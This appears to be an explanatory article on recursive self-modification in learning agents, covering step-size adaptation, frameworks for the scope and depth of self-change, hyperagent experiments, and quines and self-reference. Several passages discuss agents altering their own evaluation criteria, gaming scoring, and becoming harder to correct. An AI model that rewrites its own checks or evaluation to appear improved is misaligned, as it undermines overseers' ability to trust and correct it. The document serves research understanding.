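# Recursive self-modification in learning agents

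## What counts as an agent modifying itself

In recursive self-modification, a learning agent changes its own internals, and the changed agent then makes the next change. In this field, a learning agent is a program that takes in observations, produces outputs, and behaves differently over time because of what it has taken in. Most learning agents change in one narrow respect. For example, a neural network in training adjusts its weights, a long list of numbers, while the procedure that adjusts them stays as the programmers wrote it. Other agents can also change that procedure or their own structure, and a few can change nearly every line of their own code.

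Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, trace the idea to I. J. Good, who speculated in the 1960s about machines that could design more capable successors. They date the first concrete algorithms to 1987 and the work of Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-author of the survey. Few of the early designs were practical. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, have improved the prospects because they can read and write code.

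In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that terms such as "self-refine", "self-reward" and "self-evolve" are used for very different ambitions. A model that rereads its draft and corrects an error is described in the same terms as an agent that rewrites its own codebase.

### An agent that tracks a drifting number

A very small agent is enough to fix the terms. Somewhere a number drifts up and down at random. The agent never receives the number itself. At each step it gets an observation, which is the number plus random noise, and it moves its estimate part of the way towards that observation:

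$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \alpha\,(y_t - w_t)$$

Here $w_t$ is the estimate at step $t$, $y_t$ is the observation, and α, the step size, is a fraction between 0 and 1. The agent copies every observation, noise included, when α is 1, and never learns when α is 0. *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (Degris, Javed and colleagues, 2024) uses this task to compare methods for setting α. The paper makes the task harder by varying the speed of the drift from time to time, so a step size that suits one stretch is wrong for the next.

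A large step size α keeps the estimate close to a moving target but lets in more noise. *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (2026) bounds the accumulated error with a lag term that shrinks as α grows and a noise term that grows with α. The best α is larger when the target moves more and smaller when the observations are noisier.

The parts of the tracking agent that matter most are the estimate, the step size α, the rule that sets α, and the error measure, which is the squared gap between observation and estimate. The simplest version has no rule for α, only a fixed value chosen by a programmer. A more elaborate version sets α with IDBD (Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta), which Richard Sutton published in 1992. IDBD keeps a fading record of recent corrections to the estimate. If the newest error has the same sign as this record, the estimate has been lagging behind the number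 it tracks, and IDBD raises α. If the errors keep switching sign, the estimate has been overshooting, and IDBD lowers α.

How strongly IDBD reacts depends on another number, the meta step size, which a programmer has to choose. *Learning Feature Relevance Through Step Size Adaptation in Temporal-Difference Learning* (2019) partly accepts the objection that IDBD only moves the tuning problem up a level, but still considers the move progress.

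### Observer, performance and feedback

*Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024), a position paper from Google DeepMind, provides a usable set of definitions. It starts with a closed system, which has no inputs or outputs and changes over time. The system contains an agent, which does have inputs and outputs. An observer outside the system has a measure that defines the agent's performance. The observer can watch the agent at work, or copy it and give the copy tasks that the observer chooses.

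Because the system is closed, the observer's assessment never reaches the agent. The agent has to learn from what Schaul calls proxies inside the system, such as a loss function, a reward, a store of recorded preferences, or a critic. Whether the agent improves in the observer's judgment therefore depends on how well the proxy agrees with the observer.

For the tracking agent, suppose the observer knows the true number and scores the agent by how far its estimate is from that number. The agent has only noisy observations, so its proxy is the gap between its estimate and the next observation. The proxy is good here because the noise in the next observation is independent of the estimate, so on average it adds the same amount to every estimate's score. The step size that minimises the proxy therefore also minimises the observer's measure.

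Schaul sorts the contents of an agent into three types. Fixed elements never change through learning; the hardware and any unmodifiable code belong here. Transient elements do not carry over from one episode to the next, an episode being a single run at a task. Examples are a network's activations (the passing values that it computes while handling an input) and the state of a random number generator. Learned elements, such as weights, change lastingly in response to feedback, and their changes show up as differences in performance. The same part can belong to different types in different versions of an agent, as α does here:

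| Part of the tracking agent | When a programmer presets α | When IDBD sets α |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | learned | learned |
| Step size α | fixed | learned |
| Rule that sets α, with its meta step size | absent | fixed |
| Error measure | fixed | fixed |
| Latest observation | transient | transient |

IDBD's fading record of corrections is harder to classify. It lasts longer than any single observation, and whether it counts as transient depends on where an episode ends, which is unclear in a task without natural breaks.

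### Changed inputs and changed internals

An agent's outputs can affect the agent itself by several routes, the most common being through its environment. A program that learns a board game by playing against itself chooses moves that determine which positions it encounters, and it learns from those positions. Schaul reserves the term "self-improvement" for processes like this, in which the agent's outputs influence its later learning and its performance improves. The agent does not need to modify its own workings directly, because a training procedure that the programmers wrote can make all the adjustments.

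When an agent's outputs are of the same kind as its inputs, it can read what it has written. Schaul calls improvement that works this way recursive self-improvement, and imagines an agent that reads and writes mathematics. The agent proves small lemmas, a program checks them and adds them to a collection, and the agent uses them in later proofs. Many other writers use the phrase differently. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with the usage in which self-improvement is recursive when it increases a system's ability to improve, rather than its skill at a task. An agent that adjusts its own learning rule using numbers it cannot take back in as input would meet Yudkowsky's definition but not Schaul's.

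In both kinds of process, the agent may only be changing its future inputs. Schaul uses the term recursive self-modification for cases where an agent's actions change its own internals. In the standard mathematical model of an agent, this cannot happen because actions affect only the environment. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) argues that this is unrealistic for a physical machine, which could in principle damage its own parts or reprogram itself. In the paper's model, each action affects the environment and also selects the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that the agent will follow at the next step. The model assumes that the agent can make any change at any time, which overstates what a real machine could do.

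"Action" is a slightly narrow word for self-modification. IDBD changes α while the tracking agent runs, but the new α is not an output in the way that the estimate is. A broader definition is that self-modification is a lasting change to an agent's internals that the agent's own operation produces. By that definition, a tracking agent with IDBD modifies itself even though its outputs never affect its inputs, since the number it tracks would drift the same way without it.

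Whether performance rises is a further matter. Imagine a tracking agent that draws a fresh α at random every so often. It modifies itself, and now and then it lands on an excellent value, but it has no means of telling an excellent value from a poor one, so the next draw throws the good value away. Performance wanders without climbing. Schaul's point is the same: feedback gives learning its direction, and a process without feedback is "merely one of self-modification". (Such an α also fits badly into the division of elements, being neither fixed, nor reset between episodes, nor learned.)

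An agent that uses feedback to modify itself does not necessarily improve. Suppose a programming error makes the tracking agent score its estimate against the observation after moving the estimate towards it. With an α of 1, the estimate becomes the observation, so the measured error is always zero. Any rule that adjusts α to lower this error will push it towards 1, and the agent will end up copying noise. Chen and colleagues define self-improvement as a system's part in producing a better version of itself or its outputs, where some evaluator defines "better". By its own evaluator, the faulty agent improves until its measured error is zero, but an observer who knows the true number will usually see it get worse. Schaul's definition, which ties improvement to an outside observer, is more useful here. It also explains why one can establish that an agent has modified itself without knowing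 whether it has improved.

### Where the agent ends

Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, calls self-modification endogenous when the system's own functioning produces the change, rather than an outside intervention alone. Whether a change came from the agent depends on what counts as part of the agent, so Koch's definition requires anyone who makes this claim to state the system boundary.

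Whether a neural network modifies itself during training depends on what counts as the agent. An optimizer, the program that computes each change to the weights from the network's errors, makes the changes. If the agent is only the network, it does not modify itself. If the agent includes both the network and the optimizer, it may count as modifying itself, because the part that produces the changes belongs to the agent.

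The wider boundary is easy to draw, and Koch warns against reading much into it. Even a statue would be self-modifying if its sculptor counted as part of it. Widening the boundary changes which object is being discussed but gives the network no new abilities.

Within any chosen boundary, Koch distinguishes the part that changes, the mechanism that modifies it, and the criterion used to evaluate the change. In the training example, these are the weights, the optimizer and the loss function. In the tracking agent, they are α, IDBD and the squared gap. One of the three can change while the other two stay the same. Koch grades systems by the depth of the part that changes, which depends on distinguishing it from the other two.

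If whether an agent modifies itself depends on where we draw its boundary, the answer may seem a matter of taste. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that even whether a thermostat is an agent depends on where we draw its boundary, which variables we treat as causes, what we count as a goal, and which changes in behaviour we count as adapting. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work.

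*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) treats the boundary between agent and environment mathematically. It considers a step that processes raw observations before a learning algorithm receives them, which can be assigned to either side. Many algorithms run identically either way, but the theory about them changes. The optimal value function, which gives the best long-run reward obtainable after each action in each situation, generally differs, and assumptions that researchers rely on in their proofs can hold under one boundary and fail under the other.

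Whether an agent counts as modifying itself depends on where we draw the boundary between the agent and its environment. Moving the boundary doesn't change any weights or computation, but once it is set, whether a given mechanism lies inside it is a question of fact. It is a mistake to move the boundary between examples without saying so. Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, has a convention that anything the agent cannot change at will is outside the agent. That convention would not help here, because it would make every part of the agent modifiable by definition.

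### Fine-tuning, context windows and program files

A language-model agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, which is the program code, prompts and tools that surround the model and make it an agent. Ren and colleagues treat the model's weights and the scaffold together as the agent's lasting configuration. They distinguish this from the execution state, such as intermediate plans and cached calculations, which the agent typically discards when the task ends.

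Suppose first that engineers fine-tune a model by training it further on examples they have chosen. This makes a lasting change to the weights, but the model does not modify itself, because the change comes from outside any boundary that includes only the model and its scaffold.

The case gets harder if the model wrote the training examples. Ren and colleagues count this as a form of self-improvement, in which the agent *indirectly* induces a change by producing the data that an update rule then uses. Under Koch's stricter test, a system is not modifying itself if the mechanism that transforms it remains entirely outside the boundary, whatever the system contributed to the data. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Ren and colleagues include the update rule in their definition of the process and so in effect use the wider boundary. For the model alone, Koch's answer seems right,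 because the model has shaped its future inputs but something else has changed its weights.

Filling a model's context window, the stretch of text it can take into account at once, changes only transient elements, so it is not self-modification. The model's behaviour may shift a good deal as the text grows, and it can even pick up a new task from examples in the text. Ren and colleagues liken the cached calculations behind this ability to temporary weight changes. But the next session starts from the same weights and the same scaffold.

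The answer would be different if the scaffold saved notes to a memory file and loaded them into later sessions, because the memory is part of the lasting configuration. Test-time training, which updates a model's weights while it is in use, falls between these two cases. Chen and colleagues order such methods by how long their effects last, from refined outputs, which last for one episode, to test-time updates, which last for a session, to scaffold changes, which accumulate indefinitely. A definition of self-modification therefore needs to specify how long a change must last to count, as well as what is part of the agent.

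Finally, an agent may open the file that holds its own prompts and control code, write a new version, and run from that version afterwards. If the agent's boundary includes both the model and the scaffold, this is self-modification, because the agent's own action produced a lasting change inside the boundary. Ren and colleagues class it as *direct* modification, in contrast to the production of training data. The edit doesn't have to be an improvement. An agent that leaves a syntax error in the file has still modified itself, even if it can no longer start. If the boundary includes only the model, the same edit is a change to the agent's surroundings, like an edit to any other file.

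## How much of the agent can be changed

A tracking agent that runs IDBD and a language-model agent that rewrites its own control code both modify themselves, but the language-model agent can change far more. An agent's scope is the set of components that its own operation can change. Schaul places self-modifying agents on a spectrum by their scope and by how much access they have to their own workings. Scope and access can vary separately, because an agent can change a part of itself without any description of that part, as IDBD does whenever it adjusts its step sizes, α.

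### Widening the tracking agent's scope

At the narrowest scope, nothing in the agent changes. Suppose the tracking agent took several quick readings whenever someone asked for an estimate, reported their average, and then erased everything. The extra readings would improve the answer, but the agent would be the same at the next request. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for deployed AI models. It uses "test-time scaling" for gains from extra computation, such as sampling many answers, which typically leaves no lasting change, and "test-time learning" for gains from changing the model's state. A system can combine the two. If a model samples many answers and then trains on the one most of them agree on, the extra computation leaves a lasting change.

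The ordinary tracking agent keeps its estimate from step to step, so the estimate is in scope. Its step size, its update formula, its single stored number and its squared error are all fixed. Psychology has an update of the same form. In the Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning, published in 1972, the strength $V$ of a learned association moves towards a maximum λ by a fixed fraction of the remaining gap:

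$$\Delta V = \alpha\beta\,(\lambda - V)$$

The product αβ acts as the tracking agent's step size. A neural network in training belongs to the same class, however many weights it has, if the optimizer counts as part of the agent.

IDBD lets the agent change the step size α, which is part of its learning rule, but IDBD itself stays fixed. A programmer could add another rule to adjust IDBD's meta step size, but that rule would itself be fixed. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hyperagents* that adding levels in this way only moves the limitation up a level and leads to an infinite regress.

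Even with a perfectly chosen α, the agent can store only one number, which isn't enough for some targets. Suppose the target rises by $c$ at every step, without noise. The estimate falls behind until each correction is as large as each rise, which happens when α times the gap equals $c$. The gap therefore settles at $c/\alpha$, which is at least $c$ because α cannot exceed 1. Now let the agent add a second stored number, an estimate of the slope, whenever its errors keep the same sign for a long time. If it adds the slope to its estimate at every step, the estimate can rise with the target and the gap can shrink to zero. The agent can now change its structure, and with it the range of patterns it can represent, but the program that decides when to add the second number is still fixed.

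That program can become a general editor. For example, every thousand steps the editor might propose a change to the agent's code, run the old and new versions side by side for a hundred observations, and keep the new version if its squared error is lower. With a fixed editor, the agent may end up with a different step size, a different rule for setting it, or more stored numbers, but it will always search for changes in the same way. If the agent can also change the editor, it can lengthen the trials or stop proposing a kind of change that never passes.

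An agent may be able to edit the part that proposes changes without being able to edit the part that accepts them. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier coding agent that Zhang and colleagues build on, rewrites its own code, but its instructions for what to rewrite come from a handwritten procedure that it cannot change. In a hyperagent, the program that solves tasks (the task agent) and the program that proposes changes (the meta agent) are part of the same editable code, so the meta agent can rewrite itself. A separate program, which the meta agent cannot edit, still scores each new version and selects which versions will produce the next ones.

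The last component is the evaluation criterion, which for the tracking agent is the squared gap. An agent that could change it might switch to the absolute gap, so that one wild reading, off by 100, would add 100 to the error instead of 10,000. It might also switch to measuring the error after moving its estimate, and then settle on an α of 1, as the agent with the programming error did. In both cases the acceptance rule could still be to keep whichever version had the lower error, but the change in how error is measured would change what the agent in effect optimizes for.

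### Four regimes and five axes

Koch groups these possibilities into four regimes, according to the deepest part of the agent that a change reaches. In the fixed regime, the agent acts but its organisation does not change. In the local regime, a low-level rule changes, such as a weight or the tracking agent's estimate, but the mechanism that changes it and the criterion do not. In the structural regime, the change reaches a control rule or a modification mechanism. In the evaluative regime, it reaches the criterion used to judge other changes.

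A regime is always relative to a stated timescale. Koch's biological example is the reflex that pulls a hand away from something painful. The reflex is fixed during one withdrawal, but spinal circuits adapt over longer periods, and experimenters can condition some of their responses. The choice of lowest level is also partly conventional. If we take the estimate as the lowest-level rule, IDBD is in the structural regime because it changes how the estimate is updated. The same change is local if we start from α instead.

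Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, divide the agent differently. They describe its state at time $t$ by five components:

$$s_t = \langle A_t, H_t, Z_t, F_t, M_t \rangle$$

The agent can modify five components of itself. The algorithmic component $A$ contains the update rules, their schedules and their stopping conditions. The representational component $H$ is the family of predictors the agent can choose from. The architectural component $Z$ is the layout through which information flows. The substrate $F$ is the kind of machine and memory everything runs on. The metacognitive component $M$ selects, orders and approves changes.

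| What the tracking agent can change | Koch's regime | Axis in Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that lasts | fixed | none |
| Estimate | local | none |
| Step size α, or the rule that sets it | structural | algorithmic |
| How many numbers it stores | structural | representational or architectural |
| How it proposes and tests changes | structural, perhaps evaluative | metacognitive |
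| Error measure | evaluative | none |
| Number format and memory | no separate regime | substrate |

The first two rows have no axis because Wang and colleagues start from learning theory, where a learner picks a predictor from a family fixed in advance. Picking a different predictor from the same family is ordinary learning and changes none of the five components. Wang and colleagues therefore don't distinguish, as Koch does, between an agent that never changes and one that adjusts its parameters.

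In return, the axes separate changes that Koch groups together as structural. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a learner that sorts points between −1 and 1 into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. The learner may switch between optimizers on a short menu, which changes how it searches the available polynomials. It may also raise the degree of the polynomial, which makes new polynomials available. The difference is essential to their main theorem, in which a self-modifying agent's ability to keep learning reliably from limited data depends on whether the family of predictors it can reach stays bounded.

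Some of their boundaries are less firm. They grant that the architectural axis can be folded into the representational one, since an architecture matters to their theory only through the predictors it makes available. They keep it separate because engineers usually change the family of predictors by changing the architecture. Tuning can also fall under either the algorithmic or the representational axis. Adjusting a learning rate changes the algorithm, but adjusting a network's width changes what the network can represent.

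Wang and colleagues' scheme has no axis for the evaluation criterion. In their model, a utility function determines which changes the agent makes, but this function is not part of any of the five components. If an agent switches from squared to absolute error in order to judge its changes differently, that change is therefore not a move along any axis. For Koch it would be the deepest change, though he finds no uncontroversial example among current artificial systems.

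The schemes are hardest to reconcile on changes to the acceptance rule. Suppose the editor used to require a 5 per cent improvement and now requires 1 per cent. Wang and colleagues would class this as metacognitive, because it alters how the agent approves changes. In Koch's terms it could be structural, because the threshold is part of a mechanism, or evaluative, because his criterion includes any constraint that the agent holds fixed while judging a change, and a required margin seems to be one.

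Koch's regimes concern functional rules, not the substrate that carries them out, but the substrate can still affect learning. Suppose the tracking agent moves to a chip that stores only whole numbers. With an α of 0.1, a gap of 4 gives a correction of 0.4, which rounds to zero, so the estimate doesn't change. The formula is the same, but the agent no longer learns from small errors.

Koch's regimes are more useful for describing how deep a change goes, and the five axes for describing its effect on learning. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the axes to safety and argues that an agent able to change what it represents, how it updates or which edits it accepts can maintain its short-term performance while later corrections become less effective.

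Surveys tend to divide language-model agents by component instead. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) lists the model, context, tools and architecture, and *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) lists the prompt, memory and neural parameters. These lists are practical because they name things an engineer can open and edit, but they don't show how deep an edit goes. A single prompt may contain advice on solving a task, a procedure for revising the prompt, and a description of a good answer. If the agent uses that description to judge its revisions, rewriting the advice would be a local change, rewriting the procedure a structural one, and rewriting the description an evaluative one.

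### Scope as a partial order

Some pairs of agents can be ranked by scope. An agent that can change its estimate and α has a wider scope than one that can change only its estimate, because it can change everything the other can, plus α. But not every pair can be ranked this way, so scope is not a single scale with IDBD near the bottom and self-rewriting programs near the top.

Now compare two tracking agents. The tuner runs IDBD and always stores a single number. The builder has an α fixed at 0.1 but can add or remove a slope. Their scopes are:

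$$S_{\text{tuner}} = \{\text{estimate},\ \alpha\} \qquad S_{\text{builder}} = \{\text{estimate},\ \text{slope}\}$$

Neither set contains the other, so neither agent has the wider scope. The difference also affects performance. The tuner can lower α if the observations suddenly become noisier, but the builder cannot. If the target starts to rise steadily, the builder can eliminate the lag, while the tuner's gap stays at $c$ or more.

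This ordering is partial, which means that not every pair of scopes can be ranked. An agent that can change the estimate, α and the slope would have a wider scope than both the tuner and the builder, but that does not rank the tuner against the builder.

Agents remain only partially ordered even when they are graded by depth. The tuner and the builder both reach Koch's structural regime. A third agent that could change only its estimate and its error measure would reach the evaluative regime but, unlike the tuner, could not change α. Koch also allows that the rules within one agent may be only partially ordered, and calls his numbered levels an idealisation.

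*Beyond Individual Intelligence* describes methods that rewrite a language-model agent's prompt while its weights stay frozen, and notes that the context window and the frozen weights limit what such rewriting can achieve. Another agent might train its weights during use but keep the same prompt. Neither agent's scope of modification contains the other's. Comparing their scopes is not enough to tell which would do better on a given task, so they would have to be tested on it.

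A list of components also leaves out how freely the agent can change each one. The polynomial learner can only choose its optimizer from a menu, while an agent that writes its own update rule in code has many more options for the same component. One scope fully contains another only if the agent with the wider scope can reach every *setting* that the other can.

### What stays fixed

Researchers choose to fix many of the parts that current agents cannot change. In the main experiments of Zhang and colleagues, a hyperagent can edit its prompts, tools, memory, error handling and control flow, including how often it calls the underlying language model. It cannot edit that model, the tasks, the scoring program, the number of rounds, or the method that selects which versions to develop further. The researchers fixed these parts for safety, to stop agents from gaming the evaluation, and to keep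 runs comparable. In a preliminary experiment, they let agents modify the selection method.

The hyperagent's code is in Python, which can express any computable program, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that a hyperagent could in principle build any computable machine. Their claim concerns only what the agent can write within its own code. The agent still cannot change the scoring program, because using a general-purpose language does not enable it to edit files that someone has placed outside its reach.

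Some limits on what an agent may change are only instructions. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) includes a task prompt instructing a coding agent to change the smallest coherent set of runtime components and to leave tests, evaluation infrastructure and the logic of the evolution process alone. Whether an agent is able to change something depends on barriers such as file permissions, so anyone describing an agent's scope should check the barriers as well as the instructions.

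Even if an engineer removed every limit of this kind, some part of the agent would still be fixed, because an agent changes itself by running instructions, and something has to carry them out. The tracking agent could replace its multiplication routine with repeated addition, but it would then depend on the processor's ability to add. On a reprogrammable chip, it could rewire the circuit that adds, but it would need other circuits to load the new wiring. With a robotic workshop, it might even build itself a new processor, but that processor would still obey the laws of physics.

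Schaul defines a fully self-referential agent as one that can observe and modify any aspect of itself without indirection. He too concedes that some parts always remain frozen because of computational primitives (the basic operations that a machine provides), the substrate, or eventually physical law. Of these, only physical law is beyond the reach of every agent. Hardware is fixed for agents that cannot rebuild it, which today means practically all agents.

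"Fully self-referential" can therefore only mean that an agent can observe and change everything above a stated base. For an agent written in Python, the base might be the Python interpreter and the computer it runs on. For an agent written in machine code, it might be the processor alone. Both could count as fully self-referential, even though the second could change things that the first cannot.

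By this standard, the hyperagents in the main experiments are only partly self-referential. Zhang and colleagues themselves write that a fully self-referential algorithm should be able to modify its selection and evaluation methods too. Calling the frozen language model part of the base would be misleading, because the model writes the agent's edits and a training program could change its weights.

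Koch describes another kind of stability that is easily confused with a permanent base. An agent needs some standard to hold steady while it makes a definite decision to accept or reject a change. This does not prove that any particular standard must stay fixed forever, because the agent can revise the standard later. For example, the tracking agent might use squared error to choose α today and use some other test to revise its error measure tomorrow.

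### Koch's transfer test

A change in an agent's behaviour does not by itself show which part of the agent has changed. A tracking agent may suddenly report better estimates because its estimate has caught up with the target, or because α has improved. Koch proposes to tell such cases apart by giving the agent new tasks. If only a learned value or policy has changed, the agent should learn these tasks much as it did before, whereas a change in the learning procedure should affect how it learns several of them.

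Two tracking agents both begin with an α of 0.1 and spend some time following a fast-moving target. The first has a fixed α, while the second runs IDBD, which raises its α to 0.5. Both now have an estimate of 50. An experimenter switches IDBD off, to keep α from changing during the test, and gives each agent a new target that stays at 10, without noise, so both estimates are off by 40. The first agent closes a tenth of the remaining gap at each step, as it did before its training, and needs seven steps to bring the gap below 20. The second agent reduces the gap to 20 in one step. Resetting both estimates to another value would not remove this difference, because it comes from α.

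Well-chosen tasks can also distinguish changes that Koch's structural regime groups together. A larger α speeds recovery from a jump, while a stored slope removes the lag behind a steadily rising target, which no value of α can do.

Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment much like Koch's test, although they designed it for their own purposes. They first let hyperagents improve themselves at predicting which research papers a conference would accept and at designing rewards for simulated robots. They then moved the resulting agents to an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. To find out which part produced the benefit, they transferred the task agent and the meta agent separately and kept the meta agent fixed during the test. The table gives the median gain in test score, on a scale from 0 to 1, of the best task agent produced in 50 rounds, across five runs.

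| What the researchers transferred | Median gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.000 | 0.000–0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.000–0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550–0.660 |
| Both parts | 0.630 | 0.540–0.630 |

The transferred task agents scored zero on the new job at first, as one would expect of skills learned for other tasks. The meta agents were useful straight away because they had become better at producing task agents. In Koch's terms, this is good evidence of a structural change. The researchers had also customised a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine for the earlier tasks, but its agents gained nothing from the same kind of transfer. That version relied on the handwritten instruction procedure, which the agents could not change.

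The untrained task agent scored zero because it did not produce answers in the required format, so part of any improvement comes from getting the format right. The interval for the task agent alone is also very wide, so at least some of those runs did well without an improved meta agent. The experiment shows that the meta agents carried something useful to a new field, but it does not measure how much better they had become at improving agents in general.

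Koch's test is harder to interpret for neural networks than for the tracking agent, whose estimate and step size are separate numbers. Training a network on one task can change its weights in ways that make the next task easier to learn, even when the optimizer stays the same. Koch discusses a recurrent network (one that feeds its activity back into itself) that an outside algorithm has trained to adapt to new tasks. During a task, the network's weights stay fixed and it learns through changes in its activity. If that activity follows a fixed procedure, he counts the episode as local at most, however quickly the network adapts. The outside training did change the procedure, although it adjusted only the weights. Classifying a change therefore requires knowing both which part changed and what that part does in the agent.

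## How much of itself the agent can see

Introspective access is what an agent can read or represent of its own components. IDBD and an editor that reads the tracking agent's code before rewriting it differ in this access, but a list of what each can change would not show the difference, because both can change α.

### Representation, control and outside access

Koch separates three relations that tend to be lumped together as "access". Internal representation covers the components a system represents, internal control covers those it controls, and external access covers what a designer or observer can read or change from outside. An engineer who opens the tracking agent's configuration file can see that α is 0.1 and change it to 0.2, but this doesn't give the agent a representation of α or control over it.

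IDBD controls its step size, α, without representing it. It fetches the current value of α before raising or lowering it, but every program fetches the variables it calculates with, so fetching a value is not enough to represent it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) contrasts ordinary programs, which use values in memory, with reflective programs, which can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. IDBD is an ordinary program in this sense, because it holds no record of which stored number is the step size or of what raising it would do.

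The opposite case, an agent that can report α but cannot change it, is just as easy to build. A programmer could put α in read-only memory and add a routine that prints it on request. Koch's human example is a person who receives a detailed map of the connections in their own brain and still cannot adjust a chosen synapse.

In the remaining case, the representation helps cause the change. For example, an editor reads the line of code that limits α to 0.2, finds in a log that the errors have kept the same sign for a thousand steps, and raises the limit. Koch calls a modification reflexive when a representation of the part being changed, or of the mechanism that changes it, helps cause the change. A modification is blind if no such representation helps cause it.

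A representation can also accompany a change without contributing to it. If the agent prints α each time IDBD adjusts it, the printout is accurate, but deleting the print routine would not change α. Koch therefore wants researchers to measure separately what a system represents, what it can modify, and whether the representation affects the modification. One way to test the last of these is to falsify the representation. If the editor makes a different edit when it reads a limit of 0.9 instead of the true 0.2, the representation affects the modification.

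Access is independent of depth, because a change at any depth can be blind or reflexive:

| Part changed | Blind change | Reflexive change |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | The ordinary update moves it towards the latest observation | The agent reads in its log that a faulty sensor moved the estimate, and restores the old value |
| Step size α | IDBD raises or lowers it | An editor reads the line that sets α and rewrites it |
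| Error measure | A random mutation of the code turns the squared gap into the absolute gap | An editor reads the error formula and replaces it to reduce the weight of wild readings |

### Reflection in programming languages

Computer scientists built programs with working self-descriptions in the 1980s. The best-known example is 3-Lisp, a version of the programming language Lisp that Brian Cantwell Smith described in 1984. Lisp programs have the same form as data, so one program can easily take another apart. A program called an interpreter runs Lisp code by working through its expressions, keeping track of what each name stands for and what remains to be done.

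In an ordinary Lisp, the running program cannot reach this bookkeeping. 3-Lisp has a special kind of procedure that receives this information as data: the expression being evaluated, the current meanings of the names, and the remaining work. The procedure can inspect or alter these before the computation resumes. A tracking agent in 3-Lisp could stop halfway through an update, look up the value of "alpha", change it and carry on. In Koch's terms, a representation of the interpreter takes part in the program's execution.

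Pattie Maes generalised the idea in 1987. She required that a system's description of itself be causally connected to the system, so that a change to either would show up in the other. A comment in the tracking agent's source code that reads "α is 0.1" would lack this connection, because it stays the same when IDBD changes α, and editing it doesn't change α. Koch gives the example of a universal Turing machine, which can simulate any machine from a description, including itself. The simulation alone gives it no way to change the machine that is running.

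### How a program can obtain its own source

A 3-Lisp program gets its self-description from the language it runs in. It is less obvious how a program could produce its own complete text without such help. It cannot contain a literal copy of that text, because the copy would be as long as the whole program while being only a part of it.

The solution is to store a template with a gap in it and fill the gap with the template itself. Programmers call a program that prints its own source in this way a quine. Here is one in Python, slightly shortened from an example in Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*:

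```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

It works as follows:

1. The first statement stores the text between the quotation marks under the name `c`. In that text, `%r` marks a gap for a quoted piece of text, and `%%` stands for a single percent sign.
2. The expression `c % c` fills the gap in `c` with `c` itself, in quotation marks.
3. The result is `c = `, then the quoted template, then `; print(c % c)`. This is the whole program, character for character, and `print` displays it.

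The template is used twice, as the text around the gap and as the quoted text that fills it. John von Neumann used the same idea in the late 1940s, when he designed a machine that could build a copy of itself from loose parts. The machine carries a blueprint that describes all of it except the blueprint itself. It duplicates the blueprint without interpreting it, follows one copy to build a new machine, and attaches the other copy to the new machine.

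Kleene's second recursion theorem, from 1938, makes the trick general. Write $\varphi_p$ for the function that program $p$ computes, and treat a program as the same thing as its text. Let $f$ be any procedure that takes a program's text and always finishes with the text of some program. The theorem guarantees a program $e$ for which

$$\varphi_e = \varphi_{f(e)}$$

The texts $e$ and $f(e)$ may differ, but the two programs behave identically on every input. The proof constructs $e$:

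1. For any program $u$, let $d(u)$ be the text of a program that, given an input $x$, runs $u$ on $u$'s own text, treats the result as a program, and runs that program on $x$. Writing this text down does not require running $u$, so $d$ always finishes.
2. Let $v$ be the program that takes a text $u$ and computes $f(d(u))$.
3. Let $e = d(v)$.

By the first step, $e$ behaves like the program that $v$ produces from its own text. By the second, that program is $f(d(v))$, which is $f(e)$:

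$$\varphi_e = \varphi_{d(v)} = \varphi_{\varphi_v(v)} = \varphi_{f(d(v))} = \varphi_{f(e)}$$

Here $v$ corresponds to the quine's template, and running $v$ on its own text corresponds to filling the gap.

A suitable $f$ gives a program access to its own source. Suppose a routine $g$ takes two inputs, a program text $p$ and an ordinary input $x$. Let $f(p)$ be the text of $g$ with $p$ already filled in. Then $e$, given $x$, behaves exactly as $g$ does on inputs $e$ and $x$. If $g$ prints $p$, then $e$ is a quine. If $g$ searches $p$ for the line that limits α, then $e$ finds the limit in its own code.

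If $g$ simulates $p$ for a limited number of steps, then $e$ simulates itself. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang credit Nigel Cutland with naming this program "introspection". Without the limit on steps, the simulated program would start simulating itself in turn, and the process would never end.

An agent's source code does not describe its current state. After a day of running IDBD, a tracking agent that prints its own source would print the α it started with, because the current value is in memory, not in the program text. To describe its current state, the agent would also have to write its current values into the text.

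### Does complete self-modification need a self-description?

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang argue that some self-modifying systems must contain something like a quine. Their theorem concerns "complete directed self-modification". A system has this ability if, given any region of its source and any content, it can work out and carry out the edit that writes the content there and changes nothing else, and if it keeps the ability afterwards. They conclude that a finite system with this ability can produce its entire source, and that it does so by storing a description of its working part and expanding it.

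The theorem assumes self-containment and directedness. Self-containment means that nothing outside the system supplies it with its own source. Directedness means that the system computes each edit itself from the data available to it, which may include a reward from outside.

The proof starts with an edit that changes nothing. The result is identical to the system's current source, so a system that can write out the result can write out its own source. A literal copy of the source would not fit inside the system, and because the system is self-contained, it can't fetch a copy from elsewhere. It must therefore store a description of its source in another form and have a mechanism to expand it.

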